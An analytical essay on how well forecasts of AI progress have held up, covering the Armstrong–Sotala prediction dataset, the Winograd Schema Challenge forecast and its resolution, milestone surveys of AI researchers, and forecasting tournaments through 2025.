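The cluster could have more innocent explanations. Armstrong had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a deadline or a range. If he ever read "within forty years" as a range, the midpoint rule would have turned it into twenty. An honest forecaster can also give the same wait year after year, as the example of the 20-sided die shows. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

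They found no support for another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the data, reports a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If the law held, older forecasters would have predicted much shorter waits, making the correlation strongly negative.

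Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor, because nobody forecasting human-level AI gets any feedback. Like McCarthy, they thought new ideas are much harder to date than work that needs only time and money. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, and that this one, given its age, probably wouldn't be solved soon.

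### The mistake about experts

The study's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Many readers concluded that AI researchers know no more than other people about when human-level AI will come.

That finding rests on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace noticed that the published data had no column identifying the experts. Her *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) explains that it did have a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label.

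The comparison was therefore close to meaningless. An AI researcher who argued for a date was counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was counted as an expert. Good and Kurzweil were in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two authors about what his coding meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

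Armstrong then redid the breakdown with proper groups. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although some of them are tiny. In the cleaned-up data, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group has better judgment. People who expect human-level AI soon are probably more likely to choose a career building it, so their optimism may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

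### A small and unusual sample

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's opinion, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser found that three groups had made 46 of the remaining 65. Five predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who had mostly met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

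The people who assembled the collection had links to the same circles, so these predictions were easy for them to find. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with more friends in machine learning would have produced a rather different list. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give earlier dates than people who are asked for one. When AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people, the surveys' medians were roughly a decade later, although about half the comparisons showed little difference.

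Muehlhauser also disputes the common story that AI researchers have been promising human-level AI continuously since the 1950s. He thinks optimism peaked from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. For 1971 to 1992, the collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI, all based on extrapolating computer power.

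The cleaned-up data partly support him. All six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median for the whole collection was 30 years, and all six would fall below it by chance less than 2% of the time. The early forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic, so their failures are a poor guide to how wrong later forecasts will be.

### What a failed date can show

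By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. Armstrong and Sotala thought the gaps between prediction and predicted date were spread much the same way in these 15 as in the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are a biased sample while most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

A simplified version of its example shows why. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten predict it in 20 and ten predict it in 30. At the end of 2010 there is still no human-level AI.

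| Predicted wait | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 |

In this example, the average predicted wait is 20 years among all the predictions but under 17 among the failures. Forecasters' habits didn't change between 1980 and 2000, and the failures look more optimistic only because predictions with short waits come due first. If the failures in a real collection have the same spread as the whole, as Armstrong and Sotala thought, then later forecasters must have been giving shorter waits than earlier ones. With only 15 failures, though, the resemblance may have been luck.

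More of the dates have come due since then, but the collection still can't settle the matter. Its median date is 2030, so no more than half of the predictions can have failed by the end of 2026. These are some of the best-known dates that have passed, in the collection and elsewhere:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, for a machine that passes as human in conversation | 1950 | 2000 |
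| Simon, for machines able to do any work | 1960 | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 |
| Good | 1970 | 1984 to 2004 |
| The roboticist Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2023 |
| Elon Musk, for AI smarter than the smartest human | 2023 | 2026 |

Turing's prediction was milder than Timelines Wiki suggests. According to the wiki, he expected a machine's answers to be indistinguishable from a person's, but Armstrong and Sotala describe his estimate as a 30% pass rate. Vinge's forecast is also open to interpretation. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous tracker of failed predictions, counts it as wrong because no superhuman intelligence existed by 2023. But Vinge predicted only "the technological means to create" one, and his supporters could argue that the means existed by then.

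Musk's three-year forecast expired on November 29, 2026. He was wrong by the definitions in most surveys, which require a machine to do nearly everything a person can. Someone who judged intelligence by a single ability, such as mathematics, might disagree. As machines improve at some things and not others, the criteria for judging a forecast matter more than they did when every forecast was obviously wrong.

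### Scoring the futurists

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, avoided the problem of dates that haven't passed yet by scoring people on many smaller predictions. To avoid choosing people by their results, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those who had made enough specific predictions old enough to check. He graded each prediction as written and counted near misses as misses. He left out vague statements and claims that something "may" happen, because they can't be wrong.

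| Forecaster | Correct | How Luu chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Wikipedia's list |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% (4 of 59) | Wikipedia's list |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Wikipedia's list |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% (4.5 of 9) | From memory |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% (23 of 23) | From memory |

Luu added Yegge and Caplan because none of the futurists had done well and he wanted to see what good forecasting looked like. He acknowledges that picking people he already knew to be accurate introduces bias. Caplan's figure also comes from his own count of his bets.

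Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, while Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%. The higher figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one such admirer had cited. Much of the difference must come from his stricter grading, but he also graded far fewer predictions, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The list omitted some of Kurzweil's predictions. These include a failed prediction that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year by 2011, and a correct one from 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000.

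These percentages are a crude measure of skill. Caplan mostly bets against people who expect something dramatic, and Luu points out that this method can't warn anyone of a big change until it is very likely. Kurzweil's few successes also tended to be safe predictions, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants. The percentages also don't measure confidence. If Kurzweil had given each of the 59 predictions a 7% chance, he would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.06, compared with 0.93 if he had been certain of them all.

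Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject in detail, whereas most futurists have a "cocktail party" understanding of it. That fits his sample but not the early history of AI. Simon, Minsky and Samuel knew as much about AI as anyone alive, but their dates were wrong by decades. Yegge was mostly judging whether trends already visible in his industry would continue for another five or ten years, and Samuel was good at that kind of forecast too.

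Chess shows the difference most clearly, because Simon and Kurzweil made nearly the same forecast, that a computer would beat the best human player within ten years. Kurzweil was right, and he made his forecast after chess programs had been improving for more than three decades. Simon's forecast, which failed, was based on a program that had never entered a tournament.

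## Winograd schemas, a language test with a two-year forecast

Forecasts about language understanding are usually harder to score than forecasts about chess. The best exception is a forecast about the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short questions about pronouns. In 2017 a conference panelist predicted that no program would reach a certain score within two years, and researchers published enough scores to check the prediction.

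### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Readers seem to rely on knowing that officials may refuse a permit because they fear violence, and that wanting violence would be an odd reason to refuse one.

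In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs as a test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that he wanted something better than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Conversations are hard to judge, and chatbots that were clearly not intelligent had won some contests. Levesque argued that pronoun questions would be trivial to score and hard to game.

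He set strict rules for the pairs. The two sentences may differ in only a word or two, and both must sound so natural that a reader hardly notices the ambiguity. The answer must not be obvious from which words go together. A pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" fails, because pills can't be pregnant. A pair about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow" also fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

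The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gives the same answer to both versions, so it is right about exactly one of them and has a 50% chance of success. Any other strategy that ignores the changed word, including pure guessing, also has a 50% chance. People scored about 92% in two studies of the original kind of schema. A third study reported 86.5% but didn't describe its method, and Kocijan and colleagues treat the figure as an anomaly.

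Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the early ones in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The collection never grew past 300 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273.

### Silence, then two answers

Yudkowsky described this panel in a 2017 essay. Most of the panelists had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not happen in the next two years, and the panel mostly fell silent.

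Eventually one panelist suggested a robot that could put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other answer was Winograd schemas. Recent results had been between 50% and 60%, and the speaker felt "quite confident" that in two years "we will not get 80, 90%", whatever techniques people used.

This forecast was much better than most forecasts about human-level AI because it named an existing test, a score and a deadline. But "quite confident" isn't a probability, 80% and 90% are different thresholds, and the speaker didn't specify which set of questions to use. The wording also comes from Yudkowsky's account, which doesn't name the speaker.

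He also doesn't give the date or the name of the conference, though he left enough clues to work them out. He wrote that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present, and he mentioned a paper with a score of 70% that could have been submitted at most 44 days after the conference. This was almost certainly *Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, which appeared at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). IJCAI had extended its deadline for papers to February 20, 2017, and 44 days before that was Saturday, January 7.

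According to the schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a conference on the future of AI held a session that morning on whether and when human-level AI would happen. Hassabis was one of the eight panelists, and Yudkowsky was at the conference. The match is a fairly safe inference. The two years therefore ended on January 7, 2019.

### From coin-flipping to 90%

The speaker's "50, 60%" probably referred to the only Winograd contest held, at IJCAI in 2016. It had six entries, and the best got 58% of 60 questions right. Most of the others had only the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones.

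Those 60 questions were pronoun problems from existing texts, including children's books, rather than true Winograd schemas. The organizers used them as a qualifying round because schemas are so hard to write. In one published example, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March feeds a baby's mother while "she" dresses the child as lovingly as if it were her own, and the program has to work out which woman "she" refers to. Such sentences have no twin, so a program might find the answer from the sentence's structure.

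A score of 58% is 35 correct answers out of 60. If every question had two possible answers, someone guessing at random would score at least that well about 12% of the time, and the best of six guessers would do so more than half the time. The contest therefore gave the panelist little reason to think anyone had made progress.

The organizers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never had a second running. Commonsense Reasoning, a website that promotes the challenge, notes that the sponsor later withdrew and that its $25,000 prize is no longer available. With no official contest to settle the forecast, anyone judging it has to use scores that researchers reported for their own systems. The main ones, mostly from the tables in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, are these:

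| Date | System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Contest winner | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| **January 2017** | **Panelist forecasts less than 80% or 90%** | | |
| 2017 | Liu and colleagues' cause-and-effect system | 70 chosen schemas | 70% |
| 2018 | Program using hand-written rules and web searches | All 273 | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | All 273 | 63.7% |
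| **January 2019** | **The two years end** | | |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | All 273 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training | All 273 | 72.5% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training | Unpublished schemas | 89.0% |
| August 2019 | Another system with extra training | All 273 | 75.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with much more extra training | All 273 | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | All 273 | 88.3% |

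(Kocijan and colleagues put the 89.0% result in June 2019, but the RoBERTa paper came out in July.)

A language model can take the test without any rules about councils or permits. Researchers replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn, so that the sentence ends "because the councilmen feared violence" or "because the demonstrators feared violence". They count the version to which the model assigns a higher probability as its answer. This worked only moderately well in 2018, but it worked better with larger models, and better still when researchers trained the models further on similar questions. BERT, a model from Google, scored 60.3% in one study without the extra training and 72.5% in another with it.

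The format of the questions also affected scores. In 2018 a benchmark called GLUE included a set of unpublished schemas rewritten as questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A system might have to decide whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the sentence about the permit. Systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. In 2019 Kocijan and colleagues turned the items back into pronoun questions, and their version of BERT scored 74.7%. Someone who had checked GLUE in 2018 would have thought the models were much worse at resolving pronouns than they were.

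Yudkowsky made the opposite mistake in 2017. He wrote that a big breakthrough had come a few months after the panel, and cited the 70% paper as an example. He added that the forecaster might be getting nervous. Liu and colleagues had extracted about 500,000 pairs of causes and effects from books, news and Wikipedia. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", their system compared how strongly being heavy is associated with not lifting and with not being lifted. But they had chosen 70 problems that suited this method and labeled the key events by hand. The same group's contest-winning system got only 52.8% on all 273 sentences.

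### How the verdict depends on the details

If the two years are counted from the panel, the forecast was correct. When they ended in January 2019, the best score on the full collection was still more than 16 points short of 80%. By July a system had reached 89% on unpublished schemas, and in November another passed 90% on the published ones. The January scores gave little sign that this would happen so soon, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that breakthroughs can look distant until they are close.

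Someone who knew the forecast only from his essay might start the clock later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, from the institute where Yudkowsky works, announced the essay as a new post. Two years from then ended in October 2019, and the answer now depends on the questions:

| Two years counted from | Questions | Best score in time | Did anyone reach 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | All 273 schemas | 63.7% | No |
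| The panel | Pronoun problems like the contest's | 70% | No |
| The essay | All 273 schemas | 75.5% | No |
| The essay | GLUE's unpublished schemas | At least 89.0% | Yes |

The January date is the right one, since the speaker was talking to people in the room, but a date nine months later would have changed the score a lot. If "quite confident" meant a 10% chance that somebody would reach 80%, the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 with the panel's date and a terrible 0.81 with the essay's date and GLUE's questions.

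The higher threshold, 90%, is slightly more favorable to the forecaster. A system first passed it on the published schemas in November 2019, with 246 correct answers out of 273 (90.1%). One fewer would have left it at 89.7%. A system may have passed 90% earlier on GLUE, because Kocijan and colleagues left out most of the systems that researchers had tested there.

The phrase "regardless of the techniques people use" could also have caused disagreement. In July 2019 a symbolic program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger version of the collection, but only after people had prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When software prepared the sentences, the program solved fewer than half. A strict reader might count the higher figure, though the panelist seems unlikely to have had such help in mind.

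One correct forecast is very weak evidence that the panelist was a good forecaster. But Winograd schemas were an almost perfect answer to Yudkowsky's question. He had asked for the *least* impressive feat that would stay out of reach for two years, so the ideal answer was something that would arrive soon after the two years were up.

### What a passing score was worth

The challenge's creators expected a program that could solve it to have common sense. In 2022, two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, concluded with their co-authors that this expectation had been wrong. The test was natural for people and easy to score, but it didn't adequately test commonsense reasoning.

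Flawed questions explain very little of the success of the system that got 246 answers right. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rule about word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program could answer from that association alone. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would average only 57%. The system with 246 correct answers must have got at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

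Training on similar questions is a more serious problem. The challenge's creators never intended anyone to train a program on Winograd schemas, because the test was for programs that were supposed to handle pronouns in general. A system that has seen thousands of such questions may learn the habits of the people who write them. One popular training set contained close copies of six sentences from the test.

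In 2021, Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover flaws in the questions and knowledge leaking in from huge training sets. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. One way to tighten the scoring is to give credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right. Random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%, and a system that gets 90% of single sentences right gets between 80% and 90% of the pairs right.

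GPT-3's score is harder to explain this way, because it got 88.3% without any special training on pronoun questions. As Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, Elazar's analysis covered only systems that had such training. GPT-3 might have memorized some answers, since the schemas had been on the web for years and hundreds of papers about AI had quoted the best-known one. RoBERTa had been trained on similar questions, but memorized answers can't explain its 89% on GLUE, because nobody had released those schemas before. Since neither objection applies to both results, the results together are fairly good evidence that language models had become much better at working out what pronouns refer to.

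### A harder set, and what it became

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to find out whether the models had really acquired common sense (*WinoGrande*, 2019). They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, giving them random topics from how-to articles so that they wouldn't repeat themselves. Other workers checked the results and approved about 53,000 questions.

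The researchers then removed questions that a program could answer by exploiting patterns in the collection. They set aside 6,000 questions to train RoBERTa, then used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tested them on the rest. They threw out up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers answered correctly at least three-quarters of the time, and repeated this until few such questions were left.

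The filter removed a sentence in which William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak. A program can solve it by matching the unflattering word "weak" with the less impressive climber. Nobody had noticed this pattern when checking questions one at a time, and simple word counts mostly did not reveal it either. The filter left 12,282 questions, and the researchers kept the discarded ones as extra training material.

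People got 94% on the new test, WinoGrande. The best model got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, but only 59.4% after training on 800, which strongly suggests that much of its score came from practice. The 90.1% on the easier, original schemas came from a version of RoBERTa that had also trained on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that this record score might mean people were overestimating what the models could do.

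WinoGrande lasted only a little longer. Systems reached 84.6% and then 89.4% in 2020, and about 91% in 2021. Kocijan and colleagues also criticize its quality. By their count, 56% of the questions left after filtering no longer had their twins, and some were plainly faulty. The filtering had removed one kind of shortcut but left others that any reader could find. One question asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, just after mentioning "round tables" and "square tablecloths".

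### Right answers without the expected method

Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5%. Neither Hofstadter nor Hovy gave a date, but their predictions of how the test would be beaten were more accurate than those of its creators.

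Hofstadter was only partly right, however. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for one narrow type of question, and the extra training fits that description. But GPT-3's makers trained it to predict text of every kind, and its skill with pronouns was a by-product.

Kocijan and colleagues think they were wrong to assume that a program must solve a problem the way people do. People seem to use common sense to decide what a pronoun refers to, so the test's creators took a right answer as a sign of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues now see little evidence that language models reason this way consistently. Systems that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for it. Yet they also think that models which solve these schemas would probably solve new ones on subjects the collection doesn't cover.

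Their evidence came from models up to 2022, so it can't settle what later models understand, but the reason they give for the test's weakness still applies. In 2013 Charles Ortiz, who later helped to run the contest, was among those who wanted programs to explain their answers. The organizers decided against it because they had no clear way to grade explanations. Requiring explanations would have made a pass more convincing, but the panelist's forecast much harder to score. Forecasters who choose a test that is easy to score often accept this trade-off, and they can be right about the score without learning much about the ability that interested them.

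Researchers still use WinoGrande to compare new language models. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects scores of 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4, compared with 94% for humans. All three scored below the best systems of 2021, but those systems had been trained specifically for the task, whereas GPT-4 was given only a few examples before answering. The newest of the three models came out in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. Even a perfect score would be only six points above the human one, so the test couldn't show much about those newer models.

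## How forecasts of specific AI milestones since 2016 have turned out

The Winograd forecast was one panelist's guess about one test, but since 2016 researchers have collected hundreds of forecasts about milestones narrower than human-level AI. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to show which kinds of milestone forecasters misjudge, and whether they predict them too early or too late.

### The 2016 survey

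In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when they expected human-level AI and each of 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years.

Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023, with judges helping on the harder cases. The table compares the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues published with some of his verdicts and some later events. The last two rows come from a larger repeat of the survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues carried out in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). "Too late" means the milestone arrived before its forecast date.

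| Milestone | Forecast made | Even-odds date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | Less than a year too late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2016 | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years too late |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
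| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 | Probably small |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2016 | 2049 | Open | None yet |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2016 | 2059 | Harder theorems by 2026 | Roughly 33 years too late |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by June 2023 | At least 4 years too early |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | At least a year too early |
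| Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Open | None yet |

The theorem row is approximate because the milestone also required a machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose its own theorems. A person guided at least one of the major proofs of 2026.

Alexander called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. But this assessment depends on which version of their dates one uses. For the school essay, he used a median of 2023, which was exactly right. The published forecast, which averaged all the researchers' probability curves, was early 2026.

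The published forecasts dated about six milestones to June 2023 or earlier, but four of these had not been reached by then: Angry Birds, laundry, the video game StarCraft, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. At least eight milestones had been reached earlier than forecast, nearly all of them involving writing, speech, code or answering questions. The forecasts look balanced overall because the researchers expected the games and laundry milestones too early and the language milestones too late.

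The evidence on physical skills is thin because folding laundry was the only physical milestone whose predicted date had passed. The order of the predicted dates is more informative. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a program could write a good history essay, and to assemble any Lego set about a year before the essay.

It may never be clear whether the forecast for an AI-written bestselling novel came true. Sales depend on publicity and on who the author is, and the survey asked only whether a laboratory could produce a book good enough to make the list. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated many of the survey's questions in 2019. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they reported a forecast date of 2034, about 25 years earlier than the date they calculated from the 2016 answers.

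Zhang and colleagues pooled people's answers differently from Grace and colleagues, and the choice of method can change a forecast by years. Grace and colleagues' method, applied to the 2016 answers, predicts that AI will outperform professional testers at every Atari game by 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' method gives 2033 from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as reached in March 2020 by Agent57, a program from DeepMind, but Alexander still listed it as unreached three years later.

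### Forecasting things that had already happened

The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. They expected a machine to win at top-level poker in 2027, although one had already beaten champions in 2019. They also expected machines to sort images and write simple Python programs in 2025, but Alexander dates both to 2021.

These questions may have been unfair, because people who see a finished milestone on a list of future ones might assume they have misunderstood it. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Across the whole list, the correlation between the expected and actual order of the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

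Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever they are asked. In that case, their predicted dates should have slipped by six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas fixed dates wouldn't have slipped at all. The median slip was three years. A habit of answering "about seven years" for moderately hard problems would have produced good forecasts in 2016 and terrible ones in 2022, even if respondents' skill hadn't changed.

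### All tasks or all occupations

Nobody can mark the survey dates for human-level AI yet, but their consistency can be checked now. The 2016 survey's dates for all tasks and for all occupations were 77 years apart, and later surveys also found a large gap:

| Survey year | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 (slightly easier definition) | No comparable figure |
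| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different views beforehand.

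Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after people had been asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

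Sarma and colleagues give the simpler explanation that automating all labor requires engineers to build the technology and businesses to adopt it. But the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the need for adoption should not have affected the answers. Respondents may have ignored that instruction, which Grace and colleagues list as a possible cause.

Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military. The choice of word might sway someone inventing an answer on the spot, but not a committed supporter or opponent.

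The other wording effect in these surveys supports him, because there the two forms of the question mean the same thing. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks put it 17 years away. The answers of people asked for probabilities at fixed years put it 34 years away. The supplement to the 2016 survey includes a statistical analysis of this effect, which found that asking people to name years shortened the wait by about 29% (p = 0.04). Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) mistakenly objected in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the survey had no such analysis. The 2016 result was weak evidence, but the effect has appeared in every later round.

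Wording can matter even more for rare events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a survey in which people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction. The median was 750,000 times lower when people saw examples of unlikely events and then gave odds in the form "1 in X".

Unsettled opinions probably explain much of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they don't explain why the forecasts for occupations are always later. The warm-up questions might explain that, and researchers could test this by asking some people about occupations without the examples and others about tasks with them.

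The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 needs a different explanation, because the questions hadn't changed. The 2023 survey included researchers from more conferences, but those from the original two had much the same opinions as the rest. People probably did change their minds, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. Still, the drop was smaller than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking for a date. Earlier progress also hadn't always led researchers to expect earlier dates. When Zhang and colleagues recontacted 49 of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the group's combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though this could be chance in such a small group.

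### Contests and tournaments

AI researchers know the technology but don't usually practice forecasting. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores AI would achieve on several benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by the end of June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. Their MMLU forecast was closer: they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

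A bigger test began the following year. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
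| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these forecasts are treated as yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Someone who said 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. The four questions are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because much the same advances in language models decided them all. But the superforecasters had earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, and that skill evidently didn't carry over to AI.

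The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were far too optimistic about climate technology, so a general habit of underrating technology doesn't explain their misses on AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat that rule either. The institute also found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so readers can't use the results to decide which forecasters to believe about the end of the century.

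Public forecasts on Metaculus have a somewhat better record. Alexander cites an analysis that compared these forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with predictions from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only how often similar events have happened before. The forecasters beat the formula, but by less on the 56 AI questions than on questions in general.

### One year ahead

People do much better when they forecast next year's score on an existing test. At the beginning of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited online and fairly new to AI, made predictions for the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

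| Question | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% with a new model | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55%, or 71.7% with a new model | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
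| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Nearly half too low |
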